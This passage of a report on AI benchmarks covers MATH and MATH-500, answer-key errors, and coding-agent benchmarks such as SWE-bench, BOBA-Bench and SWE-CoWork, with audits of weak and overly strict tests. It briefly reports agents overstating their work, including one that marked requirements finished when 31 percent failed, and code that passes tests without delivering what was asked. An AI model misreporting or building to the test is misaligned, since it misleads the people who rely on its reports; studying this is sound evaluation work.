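For 84.5 percent of the problems, at least one of the 256 solutions had the right final answer, but some of these solutions were right by luck. Lewkowycz and colleagues estimate that when the vote had failed and only one solution matched the stored answer, that solution's reasoning was faulty 30 percent of the time.

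In 2023, OpenAI researchers looked for a better way to choose among a model's solutions. They paid people to label individual steps in 75,000 solutions as right, wrong or neutral, and trained a second model on the labels. In one labelled solution, the model tries to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. It writes 200,000 as 2⁹ × 5⁴, which equals 320,000, and gives 320,000 as its answer. The labeller marked the factorisation as wrong and stopped there. According to systems-analysis.ru's *MATH-500*, an online overview, the second model picked the best of up to 1,860 solutions per problem, and the system solved 78 percent of 500 test problems.

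The reasoning models of 2024 work on a problem for much longer than earlier models before they answer. They learn to do this through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Contest mathematics suits this method well because training can reward attempts the same way a benchmark grades them, by comparing each answer with a stored one. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports a MATH score of 94.8 percent for o1, against 60.3 percent for GPT-4o, which was not a reasoning model. OpenAI found that o1 kept improving with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think.

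*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a test of whether reinforcement learning can produce this without examples to copy. The researchers used a 7-billion-parameter model released before o1, so it could not have learned from the written reasoning of such models. After about 10,000 training updates, it scored 22.3 percent on a test where GPT-4o scored 9.3 percent. DeepSeek also trained small models on solutions written by R1, its large reasoning model. The smallest of these scored 83.9 percent on MATH, according to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of follow-up work.

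| Date | Model | Score | Answers per problem | Test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 6.9% | One | 5,000 |
| June 2022 | PaLM, 540 billion | 8.8% | One | 5,000 |
| June 2022 | Minerva, 540 billion | 33.6% | One | 5,000 |
| June 2022 | Minerva, 540 billion | 50.3% | Vote among 64 | 5,000 |
| 2023 | OpenAI model with step checker | 78% | Best of up to 1,860 | 500 |
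| September 2024 | GPT-4o | 60.3% | One | 500 |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | 85.5% | One | 500 |
| September 2024 | o1 | 94.8% | One | 500 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | Average over 64 | 500 |
| January 2025 | Small model trained on R1's solutions, 1.5 billion | 83.9% | One-try success rate | 500 |

The first and last rows show the forecast's error most clearly, because both models have 1.5 billion parameters. The forecast assumed that only size would change, but the kind of training data, the training method and the practice of answering immediately all changed. Much of the newer model's performance comes from training on solutions generated by a far larger model, but nobody has built a model within 20 orders of magnitude of 10^35 parameters.

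There was a hint of this in the 2021 paper, where the smallest GPT-2, after training on millions of practice exercises, did about as well as a GPT-3 model 130 times its size that had not seen them. Hendrycks and colleagues did qualify their forecast with "if scaling trends continue", and they expected written-out steps to become useful once models made fewer mistakes. They were less right that progress would need a conceptual breakthrough to get started, since Minerva's gain over PaLM came from training on more mathematical text, and the voting that took it past 50 percent is a very simple method.

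### MATH-500

The 500 problems in the later rows are a subset called MATH-500, which OpenAI's researchers created for their work on labelling steps. They worried that a model trained repeatedly on the same 7,500 problems would learn their peculiarities, so they moved 4,500 test problems into the training set and kept 500, chosen at random, for testing. The 500 cover all five difficulty levels, though readers sometimes assume from the name that they are the hardest problems in MATH.

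Anyone who trains on the enlarged set can test only on the remaining 500 problems, which is one reason the subset replaced the full version. Another is probably the amount of computation the full version requires. DeepSeek estimated R1's score from 64 answers to each problem, which comes to 32,000 long answers on MATH-500 and would have been 320,000 on the full test set.

Testing on only 500 problems makes the score less precise. Each problem counts for 0.2 percentage points, and for a model near 97 percent, a different random choice of 500 problems could easily move the score by a point or more. The problems and answers have also been online for years, so some models may have memorised them.

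By September 2024 OpenAI had said that MATH no longer distinguished between the best models, and it switched to the AIME for its main comparison. GPT-4o solved 12 percent of the 2024 AIME problems and o1 solved 74 percent.

### Errors in the answer key

A model can get a perfect score only if every answer in the key is right and the grader can recognise it. *ASyMOB* (2025), which introduces a symbolic algebra benchmark, puts the rate of mislabelled answers and formatting errors in existing mathematics benchmarks at up to 5 to 10 percent. In one of its examples, from another contest collection called OlympiadBench, the right answer is ½√x, but the key has a stray comma between ½ and √x, so a grader that follows the key rejects the correct expression.

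Newer and harder benchmarks can have far more flawed problems. *FrontierMath*, from the research group Epoch AI, contains difficult problems written by mathematicians. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that after an AI-assisted review, Epoch AI revised 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42 percent in total. MATH should have fewer flaws, since its problems come from real contests and many people have worked through them.

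None of these figures comes from a check of MATH itself, but model scores roughly limit how many stored answers can be wrong, because a model that solves a problem correctly will fail it if the stored answer is wrong. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.3 percent on MATH-500, so at most 2.7 percent of the problems, or 13 or 14, can have answers that are wrong or impossible to match, unless R1 repeated some of the key's mistakes. It may have done so, particularly if it had seen the stored answers in training.

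Small models show the same pattern. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compares four versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs. They solve 82.9 to 90.6 percent of the problems on a single try, and 96.1 to 97.3 percent when given 64 tries. Some of the remaining problems may be too hard for models this small, and others may have a wrong answer in the key.

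Someone would have to read those problems to find out. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) describes a way to do this for saturated benchmarks by running several models, inspecting each question where one of them disagrees with the stored answer, and then correcting the answer or dropping the question. This gives only a minimum count of wrong answers, because it misses any that all the models also give. Until somebody publishes such a check for MATH-500, there is little point in comparing two models that both score above 97 percent.

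### Who still uses MATH

As with the early coding tests, developers of the leading models have mostly stopped publishing MATH scores, but researchers still use the benchmark to test methods on smaller models. *CITER* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies a way of saving computing power in which a small model writes the easy words of an answer and a large model writes the important ones. The full MATH test set helps to measure how much accuracy is lost. MATH can serve this purpose without challenging the best models, as long as the small model does noticeably worse on it than the large one.

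*Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026), a study of training models to write proofs, uses MATH-500 as one of several tests of final answers, with four attempts per problem. For longer solutions, it uses a second model to look for the first error in the steps, which exact match can't do.

*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses MATH-500 to test methods for spotting faulty reasoning. It checks the final answer instead of the steps, on the assumption that flawed steps and wrong answers usually occur together. Minerva's results suggest that this assumption is fair for easy problems but weaker at level 5. The test also needs a model that still gets a reasonable number of problems wrong.

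### What the format rewards and leaves out

One of the harder problems among the 20 asks for the smallest possible value of

√(58 − 42x) + √(149 − 140√(1 − x²))

where x lies between −1 and 1. The direct approach is to differentiate, which gets messy. A contestant with a good eye notices that 58 is 3² + 7² and 42 is 2 × 3 × 7. By the law of cosines, if x is the cosine of an angle, the first square root is the third side of a triangle with sides 3 and 7 around that angle. The second square root is the third side of a triangle with sides 7 and 10, around the angle that makes up the rest of a right angle. Put the triangles together along the side of length 7, and the two square roots form a path between a point 3 units along one arm of the right angle and a point 10 units along the other. The shortest path is a straight line, so the answer is √(3² + 10²) = √109.

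This is problem-solving in the sense Hendrycks and colleagues meant, and a model that finds the triangles without having seen the problem before has done something impressive. But the contestant gets a good deal of help, because someone has already made sure that the problem has an answer, that the answer fits on one line and that the solution is fairly short. The problem's author arrived at the odd-looking numbers by starting from the triangles.

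The format also rewards unjustified answers. In the problem with ab = 8, a person could try a few values on a calculator, see that the expression never seems to drop below 8, and get full marks. For a mathematician, the main work is showing why it can't. When Lewkowycz and colleagues collected university problems for Minerva, they left out every question that asked for a proof because their software could not mark one.

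Mathematical research involves choosing questions as well as finding proofs. A mathematician often doesn't know whether a statement is true, whether a proof is within reach or whether anyone would care about the result. Some of the most valuable work introduces a definition or theory that makes old problems easier. A benchmark that depends on stored answers can't include such tasks, because nobody could write down the answer in advance.

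## How benchmark tasks differ from practical work

The data team's first premise is that the benchmark's tasks resemble the team's work. Suppose a supermarket chain asks one of the team's analysts whether its loyalty card brings customers back more often. She has to find the sales records, which are split between two systems. She removes refunds and merges duplicate customers. She asks the client what "more often" means, and learns that they want to compare visits per month with the year before the card. Then she calculates the figures, looks into an odd jump in March, and explains that card holders may already have been regular shoppers before they got the card.

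A DS-1000 problem covers the calculation step of a data analysis and sometimes a little of the data cleaning. It might include a small table of customers and dates and the table the user wants, and the model has to write the few lines of Pandas that turn one into the other. Someone has already found the data, decided what to count and described the result.

Newer benchmarks include some of the steps that earlier ones left out. Most of them test software engineering, because software projects keep public records of what people asked for, what developers changed and which tests the change had to pass.

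### Working inside existing code

HumanEval and DS-1000 test models on writing new code with very little surrounding context, while SWE-bench tests agents on changing real projects. SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects (Deng, Da et al., *SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025).

Each task began as an issue (a bug report or feature request) posted on GitHub. Say a user reports that a calendar library crashes on 29 February. A developer writes a fix and tests for it, and submits both as a pull request, a proposed change to the shared code. The project's maintainers then merge it, accepting it into that code. The benchmark's builders give an agent the text of the report and the code as it stood just before the fix. They hold back the developer's tests, which become the hidden tests, and the fix, which becomes the reference solution.

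The agent has to find the relevant files, edit them and submit the result. The grader then runs two groups of tests. The first group fails on the old code and passes on the developer's version, so it checks that the crash is gone. The second passes on both, so it checks that the agent hasn't broken anything else. The issue counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes.

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in 2024, consists of 500 of these tasks that people had checked. Headline scores on it have passed 70 percent (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, *Position*, 2026). Deng and colleagues at the data company Scale AI considered many of the tasks trivial because 161 of the 500 require changing only one or two lines.

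SWE-Bench Pro has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects in several programming languages. It excludes changes of ten lines or fewer, and its reference solutions average 107 lines across four files. People rewrote each request and added a list of requirements. Of the tasks, 731 are public and 858 are held back to test later whether developers have tuned their models to the public ones. The other 276 come from the private code of 18 startups.

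In September 2025 the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 43.6 percent of the public tasks. The best score on the startup tasks was 17.8 percent. Both models with results on the two sets did far worse on the startups' private code. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 42.7 to 9.1 percent, and GPT-5 from 41.8 to 15.7 percent. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of navigating company code. Some of the public projects may also have been in the models' training data, or the startups' tasks may have been harder for other reasons.

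Those models are now more than a year old. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports scores for newer ones on code licensed from private companies. One task begins with a complaint that "every invoice this service issues is coming out untaxed". Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some need an outside tax service to provide a rate for each buyer's address, and some charge no tax. The agent must work out which rule applies to each business, exempt certain customers, and file each sale once the customer has paid.

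In September 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 succeeded in 38.8 percent of its attempts and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 33.8 percent. Each model had eight attempts at each of ten tasks, so the gap is four attempts out of 80. Ten tasks are too few to represent company software in general, but the results suggest that code of this kind was still much harder for the leading models than Verified.

### Incomplete requests

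Benchmark requests are often much more precise than the supermarket's, which did not tell the analyst which columns to group. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* gives an example from SWE-Bench Pro, in which the task is to let Open Library, an online book catalogue, fetch missing details from Google Books. The 6,008-character instruction specifies which functions the agent must write, which files they belong in, and what they should return. Snorkel AI compares it with a 639-character chat message that mentions no functions or files, and argues that engineers' real requests are more like the chat message.

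Deng and colleagues included this detail because the hidden tests call functions by name, so a working solution that used different names would fail. Telling the agent which names to use made the grading fairer, but it also took some of the design work out of the task.

Senior SWE-Bench uses short requests and has an AI agent adapt the tests to each solution. The top model on its leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.8, succeeds 24.0 percent of the time. Solutions must also avoid bloated code and follow the project's conventions, so the short requests can't fully explain the low score.

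Giving agents the same task with and without the missing information isolates the effect better. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Take It From Here*, where agents take over a half-finished project and have to work out the current requirements from earlier conversations. The agents delivered everything in 4.95 percent of cases, and in 8.11 percent when the researchers supplied the correct requirements. With six combinations of model and harness and 37 tasks, those rates correspond to 11 and 18 successes out of 222.

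Misreading the history caused some of the agents' failures, but they failed most of the tasks even when given the correct requirements. With those requirements, the code compiled 96 percent of the time and the old features kept working 91 percent of the time, but the tests of the new features passed only 9 percent of the time. Either the agents rarely finished the new work, or the tests depended on details that the requirements didn't specify.

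According to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, Artificial Analysis, which independently compares models, has replaced SWE-Bench Pro in its indices with DeepSWE, a benchmark with shorter prompts.

### Long tasks and chains of tasks

A model answers a DS-1000 problem in seconds or minutes, while a data analysis can take a person days. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) introduced 20 much longer software tasks, with an average attempt using 27.2 million tokens. In June 2026 the leading agents solved fewer than 30 percent of them. Tasks this long are usually also more difficult, so it is hard to tell whether the agents lost track of the work or would have failed at some of the steps even in isolation.

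In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026), who work at Amazon, present BOBA-Bench, a benchmark that strings together requests that agents can nearly always complete on their own. It has 280 chains of 20 requests each, taken from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. A language model wrote each request from tests that the projects' developers had added.

An agent works through a chain of requests in order, building on its own earlier code. It starts each request in a fresh conversation, without being told whether the previous one passed. Ten agents completed an average of 95 percent of individual requests and 51 percent of chains. Claude Opus 5.5 completed the most chains, at 66.7 percent.

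Much of that drop comes from errors compounding over a chain of requests. An agent that gets each request right 95 percent of the time, with errors occurring independently, would complete 20 in a row without a mistake only 36 percent of the time (0.95^20). The agents completed 39 percent of chains without failing a request or breaking a feature. The 51 percent figure is higher because it measures only the final code, so it includes chains where an agent happened to repair an earlier mistake.

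Knowing this does not help a user who needs all 20 changes to work. But the fall from 95 to 51 percent does not by itself show that one mistake causes others, so Cuadron and Gupta compared requests by how many earlier ones were still failing when the agent began.

| Model | Chains completed | Success on next request, no earlier failures | One failure | Two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
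| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 96.5% | 93.6% | 91.9% | 78.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 95.8% | 92.2% | 86.0% | 61.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 93.9% | 89.4% | 78.3% | 69.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 83.7% | 82.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 92.1% | 87.1% | 79.9% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 90.7% | 84.2% | 75.9% | 66.5% |

Some of this decline occurs because difficult requests tend to come together. To account for this, Cuadron and Gupta gave agents the same requests on the developers' own, correct code, and the agents failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often. Agents did almost as well on their own code as on code written by people when their code had passed the tests, so the harm comes from undetected mistakes. In the supermarket analysis, a forgotten refund would have the same effect, because every later calculation would run without errors but give a wrong figure.

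BOBA-Bench is a harsher test than most everyday use of these tools, because a person who opens the program will often notice that something is wrong. When the researchers imitated this by telling agents "verification failed" after each failed request and allowing one repair, chain completion rose from 51 to 59 percent. The repairs also increased, by 3 to 9 percentage points, the share of chains in which a working feature broke.

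### Information that other people hold

*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) describes a benchmark in which coding agents must ask questions to find out what a task requires. It has 101 assignments, each in a different real project, and places the agent in a simulated company with 26 colleagues. The agent starts with a brief handover note and has to collect the requirements from colleagues and company records, some of which contradict one another.

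The two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, each passed about 63 percent of the tests for new features. Opus 5.5 fully completed 7 of the 101 assignments and GPT-6 Astra 8, according to KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (2026), a German news report. None of the other nine models completed more than one.

Opus 5.5 sent 93 percent of its first questions to the right person but obtained only 64 percent of the requirements that colleagues held. It never followed up in 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait. Of the 826 requirements it reported as finished, 255 (31 percent) failed their tests.

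Poor communication with people does not seem to fully explain the agents' failures. When the researchers gave two of the models the complete requirements at the start, GPT-6 Astra's share of passed tests rose from 63 to almost 79 percent, but it completed the same number of assignments, 8.

The size of the assignments is a more likely reason for the low completion rate. The average reference solution adds nearly 3,000 lines of code across 60 files, almost 30 times as many lines as in SWE-Bench Pro, and an assignment with even one failed test doesn't count as complete. A model could complete under 8 percent of these assignments and still do well on smaller requests. The 63 percent figure has its own problem, because a company can't necessarily use a partly finished feature.

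Results from another simulated workplace are more encouraging. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tested 18 models on 56 simulated workdays, each with nine business systems, a company handbook and 15 colleagues. The agent has to handle routine duties and a project it can't finish without the colleagues' help. A day counts as solved only if the agent meets every responsibility and does nothing forbidden.

Claude Fable 5.2 solved 39 of the 56 days, or 69.6 percent, and Gemini 4 Carbon solved 55.4 percent. Thirteen of the models scored below 20 percent. Fable 5.2 is newer than the models that lead SWE-CoWork and BOBA-Bench, having been released on 9 November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). ORGWorld also doesn't require an agent to write thousands of lines of code. Still, a current model can evidently complete most days of work that depend on other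 people, at least when those people are simulated.

Language models play the colleagues in SWE-CoWork. *CoworkerBench* (2026), a similar benchmark for office work, acknowledges that simulated colleagues may be more cooperative or patient than people. A real colleague might be on holiday, misunderstand the question or give an outdated answer.

### Who checks the result

The supermarket's managers would judge the analysis partly on things that no test covers, such as whether it includes the caveat that the card may not be the cause. Reiter raised a similar problem with SWE-bench in *Do LLM coding benchmarks measure real-world utility?* (January 2025). He called it the best coding benchmark he knew, but pointed out that a passing solution could still be insecure, slow or hard for the next programmer to understand.

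*sudo L7* (2026) tests whether agents can do the job of a staff engineer, a senior position that involves more than writing code. More than half of its pass criteria concern something other than whether the code works. An agent can write a correct program and still fail because it overstated what it had done or did not mention a risk. The strongest agents pass about half of their attempts.

In many companies, a change also needs approval from several people. *SWE-Team-Bench* (Wang, Yuan and Jiang, 2026) adapts SWE-bench issues so that four or five agents, acting for different users, share the evidence and the power to approve a change. The agents completed the approval process far more often than their code passed SWE-bench's tests, so their agreement was poor evidence that the change was correct.

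For BOBA-Bench, Cuadron and Gupta gave ten models finished pieces of code, half of them wrong, and asked each model whether to accept them. The models were right 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Seven models accepted most of the wrong code, while the other three rejected around half of the correct code. This is worrying for companies that plan to have one agent check another's work, although reviewers with more information or better tools might do better.

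Scores also depend a good deal on how strict the checker is. Faisal (2026), in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*, reports that the payments company Stripe tested agents on connecting software to its service. The average score was 78.1 percent, but only 29.4 percent of attempts passed every required check. The lower figure is more relevant for a payment system, though the higher one may be more relevant for a first draft that a programmer will finish by hand.

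The closest of these tests to the analyst's job used real tasks from Epoch AI, whose staff collect and analyse data. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on these tasks. None met what Epoch calls its employee standard, not even the two models at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities. A model that falls short of this standard can still save an employee hours of work, but the team that ranks models by general benchmark scores should not assume that the top-scoring model can take over an analyst's whole task.

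### Whether coding benchmarks measure the wrong thing

Gorinova and colleagues go further in their June 2026 position paper, arguing that coding benchmarks are misaligned with the way people now build software with agents. They work at Tessl, a London company, and have built a system in which several agents divide up a project, write the code and review one another's changes. They make three main criticisms.

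A score published under a model's name reflects both the model and its harness. On Terminal-Bench, which sets tasks in a computer's command line, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0 percent with one harness and 79.8 percent with another. Gorinova and colleagues want leaderboards to record the exact harness and software environment, and to require at least one extra run in which something other than the model changes.

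This is their strongest point, and the wide range of DS-1000 scores for GPT-4o supports it. The Terminal-Bench figures may exaggerate the difference a customer would see, because companies that submit a harness to a leaderboard have a reason to tune it for that test. BOBA-Bench also gives some evidence that the benefits of a better harness are limited. Cuadron and Gupta ran four models in three other harnesses, and no model completed more chains than before. Some completed fewer, and the models failed at largely the same requests. A harness can help an agent find files and run commands without helping it detect its mistakes.

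SWE-bench may fail an agent that solves a problem with a different design from the developer's. Its tests come from the developer's pull request, and they can depend on choices such as what a function is called or where one function ends and another begins. Gorinova and colleagues make a broader criticism, that many benchmarks grade an answer by its closeness to a single reference solution, and give SWE-bench as the main example. That description is too strong for SWE-bench, which runs the agent's code, so a fix that looks nothing like the developer's can pass.

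They recommend tests of behaviour that any good solution should have. For the calendar library, such a test could write out every date in a century, read each one back, and check that none has changed, which would work with many designs. Testing whether a new feature fits well into a large program is much harder, and Gorinova and colleagues call this the main open problem. To deal with it, SWE-Bench Pro spells out the design in the request, which makes the task less like real work. Senior SWE-Bench instead lets an AI agent adapt the tests, so the grade depends on another model's judgment.

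Their remaining objection is that a developer can't tell from one overall score what to fix. An agent may fail because the model is weak, because the harness didn't make the right file available or because the request was unclear. They propose testing these parts separately as well as together. BOBA-Bench and SWE-CoWork show that researchers can also learn a lot from testing the whole system if they change one condition at a time, as when SWE-CoWork supplied the full requirements. However, such experiments need many extra runs, which ordinary leaderboards don't include.

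Gorinova and colleagues accept that scores for whole systems reflect real use, but they object to relying on those scores alone and crediting them to the model. The combined score is the useful one for a customer who buys a particular agent in a particular harness to fix issues like those in SWE-bench. A customer who wants to put the same model into its own system needs to interpret that score more carefully.

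### The case for narrow tests

Gorinova and colleagues compare their proposal to ordinary software testing, in which programmers use small tests of single parts and large tests of the whole program. HumanEval and DS-1000 can serve as the small tests, and they have some practical advantages over the realistic benchmarks.

Benchmark tasks are far cheaper to run than practical work. GPT-5.4 completes a DS-1000 item for about 4 cents. An average SWE-Marathon attempt uses 27.2 million tokens, which would cost about $218 at Fable 5.2's list price of $8 per million input tokens, before any discount for text the model has already read. Output tokens cost five times as much, so the total could be higher. A researcher who wants to try 20 versions of a training method can afford to run DS-1000 on each.

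When each task takes fewer resources, a benchmark can also include more tasks, which makes its scores steadier. Cuadron and Gupta put the margin of error at 4.4 percentage points for SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, and 29.8 points for SWE-Milestone, which has seven long tasks.

Narrow tests are also better at locating a weakness. If a model does well on the NumPy items in DS-1000 and badly on the PyTorch ones, the data team knows to be careful with its PyTorch code, and someone can read a wrong four-line answer in a minute. When an agent fails a SWE-CoWork assignment, the cause could lie in any of 60 files or in a question it didn't ask three hours earlier. The SWE-CoWork researchers used another language model to classify the agents' actions.

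The realistic benchmarks can also make models look worse than they would on everyday work. *CoworkerBench* kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed at least once, and Deng and colleagues removed every change of ten lines or fewer. The 161 tiny changes in SWE-bench Verified were all real, needed fixes. Leaving out such work makes a benchmark better at separating strong models, but the benchmark then lacks the mix of easy and hard tasks in a programmer's week. Reiter describes a study of 26 engineers in which an AI assistant saved much more time on repetitive tasks than on complex ones.

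How closely DS-1000 resembles the data team's work therefore depends on how the team uses the model. If the analyst plans the job herself, asks for one calculation at a time and checks each result, most of her requests will look like DS-1000 items, and many will be easier. If she forwards the supermarket's email and waits for a report, BOBA-Bench and ORGWorld resemble her request more closely. The team could record its requests to the model for a few weeks to see which use is more common, and then try both models on a sample of those requests.

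## Whether passing the tests means the work is right

A team that tries two models on a sample of its own requests still has to decide which answers are good enough. Benchmarks use tests for this, and the data team's second premise is that code that passes them would also satisfy a competent colleague. That premise treats three different standards as one: passing the tests, doing what someone asked for, and being acceptable to the people responsible for the project.

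Suppose the supermarket analyst asks a model for a function that counts each card holder's visits, with two receipts on the same day counting as one visit. The test has one customer with receipts on 3, 10 and 17 May, and a function passes if it returns a column called "visits" containing the number 3. Here are four functions the model might write.

| What the function does | Passes the test | Does what she asked | Team would accept it |
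|---|---|---|---|
| Counts receipts | Yes | No | No |
| Counts days, with 40 lines copied from the team's date-cleaning code | Yes | Yes | No |
| Counts days, using the team's existing date-cleaning function | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, but names the column "visit_days" | No | Yes | Yes |

Counting receipts is a false pass, because it gives the wrong answer when a customer returns the same day, and the test doesn't include that case. The copied code gives the right answers, but a colleague would reject it because any bug in the date cleaning will have to be fixed twice. The function with the "visit_days" column is a false fail, because the analyst never told the model what to call the column.

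### Tests that accept wrong code

HumanEval has an average of only 7.7 tests per item, so incorrect code could easily pass. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvalPlus, a tool that adds tests to existing benchmarks. EvalPlus uses ChatGPT to write some tricky inputs for each item, then makes many more by changing those slightly. It compares the output of the model's code on every input with that of a correct solution. The extended benchmark, HumanEval+, has about 80 times as many tests as the original.

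One HumanEval problem asks for the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's program found the common elements and sorted them, then converted the list to a Python set and back to remove duplicates, although none were left. Sets don't keep their elements in order, so this last step can undo the sorting. The output happened to be in order on all of HumanEval's tests, but when both lists are [6, 8, 1], the program returns [8, 1, 6].

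GPT-4's score fell from 88.4 percent on HumanEval to 76.2 percent on HumanEval+, so about one in seven of its solutions that passed HumanEval's tests was wrong. Liu and colleagues also found defects in HumanEval's reference solutions for about 11 percent of the problems.

SWE-bench has a similar weakness, although its tests come from real projects. Developers wrote the tests to check their own fixes and had no reason to test for mistakes they hadn't made. According to *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), SWE-bench also runs only the test files that the developer changed, so an agent's patch (its code change) can break another part of the program unnoticed. In one task, the algebra library SymPy wrongly raises an error saying that an ordinary point has imaginary coordinates. Some patches fixed this but also stopped SymPy from raising the error when it should.

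*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write extra tests for SWE-bench and found 345 wrong patches that the benchmark had marked as passing. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added tests to SWE-bench Verified for code that the original tests never reached, then generated plausible but wrong patches and added tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 previously passing patches from the leaderboard's top 30 agents, or 19.8 percent. The leading agent's score dropped from 78.8 to 62.2 percent, which put it in fifth place.

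The 19.8 percent is far above the 1.8 percent of false passes that Lai and colleagues found by hand in DS-1000, but the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. One of the tasks in *SWE-ABS* concerns how Django, a framework for building websites, gives a database password to another program that accepts only text. Twenty-five patches left out the conversion to text but passed because the original test uses only text passwords. This is a real bug, but few users would encounter it. The 19.8 percent includes patches with faults like this as well as patches that fail in ordinary use.

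Code can also pass every test without being what was asked for. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents receive a working data table written in one web framework and have to rebuild it in another as a library that other programmers can reuse. The tests check on-screen behaviour, which requires a page, so they run on a demonstration page. An agent could pass them all with a page that works but still not deliver a usable library.

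### Tests that reject right code

Engineers reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench tasks to select the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. According to *Multi-step SWE* (2026), they flagged 61.1 percent of the 1,699 for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3 percent for unclear descriptions.

Many unfair tasks got through anyway. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a February 2026 audit of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found material faults in the tests or description of 82 of them (59.4 percent).

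One of the 82 comes from Pylint, a program that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of it. A user asked for the diagrams to include the data types that programmers had written in their code. The developer who added this feature wrote a new function for part of it, called get_annotation, and the tests import that function by name, even though the name doesn't appear in the user's request. An agent could produce exactly the diagrams the user wanted without defining get_annotation, and the tests would crash with an import error before checking the diagrams.

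OpenAI classed 35.5 percent of the audited tasks as having tests that require a particular implementation. In another 18.8 percent, the tests check for features that the description leaves out. For example, one SymPy developer fixed three issues with a single pull request. The benchmark's builders copied the text of only one issue into the task but kept the tests for all three. Models often fixed the issue described in the task but failed the tests for the other two. Another 5.1 percent of the tasks had other faults.

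The 59.4 percent applies only to tasks that o3 found hard, and unfair tasks are bound to be more common among those. The 82 tasks are 16.4 percent of the whole benchmark, but they made up a large part of the remaining room for improvement. An agent that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6 percent, and the best published score was already 80.9 percent.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, searched all of Verified for overly strict tests. They gave two language models each task's description and tests, asked whether every reasonable fix would pass, and flagged the task as too strict only if both models answered no. On tasks people had already assessed, this method caught 89 percent of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 4 percent of the good ones. It flagged 23 percent of Verified and 35 percent of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro.

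In one of the flagged tasks, a date form in Django crashes when someone submits an enormous year. The person who reported the bug wants the form to stop crashing, but never mentions the exact text "0-0-0", which the tests require it to return. A programmer might sensibly return whatever the user typed, as the form already does with other invalid dates, but that solution would fail the tests.

The top 30 submissions solved an average of 31 percent of the flagged tasks and 88 percent of the others. The gap could arise because the flagged tasks are harder, so Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the strict tests and then regraded 2,186 failed patches. This time 61 percent passed, and counting them as solved would raise scores by up to 12 percentage points.

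Part of that gain is probably spurious. When the model had to loosen the tests of tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29 percent of the failed patches passed, which suggests that loosening lets in some wrong patches along with right ones. Still, the correction is large. It raises agents' scores by up to 12 points, whereas the changes in *SWE-ABS* lower the leader's score by 16.6. Both teams studied top-30 submissions to the same benchmark. The errors from tests that are too strict and tests that are too loose partly cancel in an average score, but either kind can give the wrong result for a particular patch.

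### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In February, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Five months later, it audited SWE-Bench Pro too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious, and OpenAI had these reviewed twice. In one review, AI agents with access to each project's code investigated every flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. In a separate review, five experienced engineers examined each flagged task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI estimated the true figure at about 30 percent and withdrew its recommendation. It did not closely examine the 445 tasks that the filter had let through in either review, so both counts could be too low.

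The best model had by then passed 587 of the 731 public tasks, or 80.3 percent. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, about 219 are broken and 512 are sound. Even if the model solved every sound task, it must also have passed at least 75 broken ones, or 34 percent of them. That minimum is 28 percent if 200 tasks are broken and 42 percent if 249 are. The true share is probably higher, because the model is unlikely to have solved every sound task.

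One reason a model can pass a broken task is that OpenAI also counted a task as broken if its tests were too weak, and a task with weak tests is easier to pass than it should be. The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. The agents put the figure at 4.1 percent, or 30 tasks.

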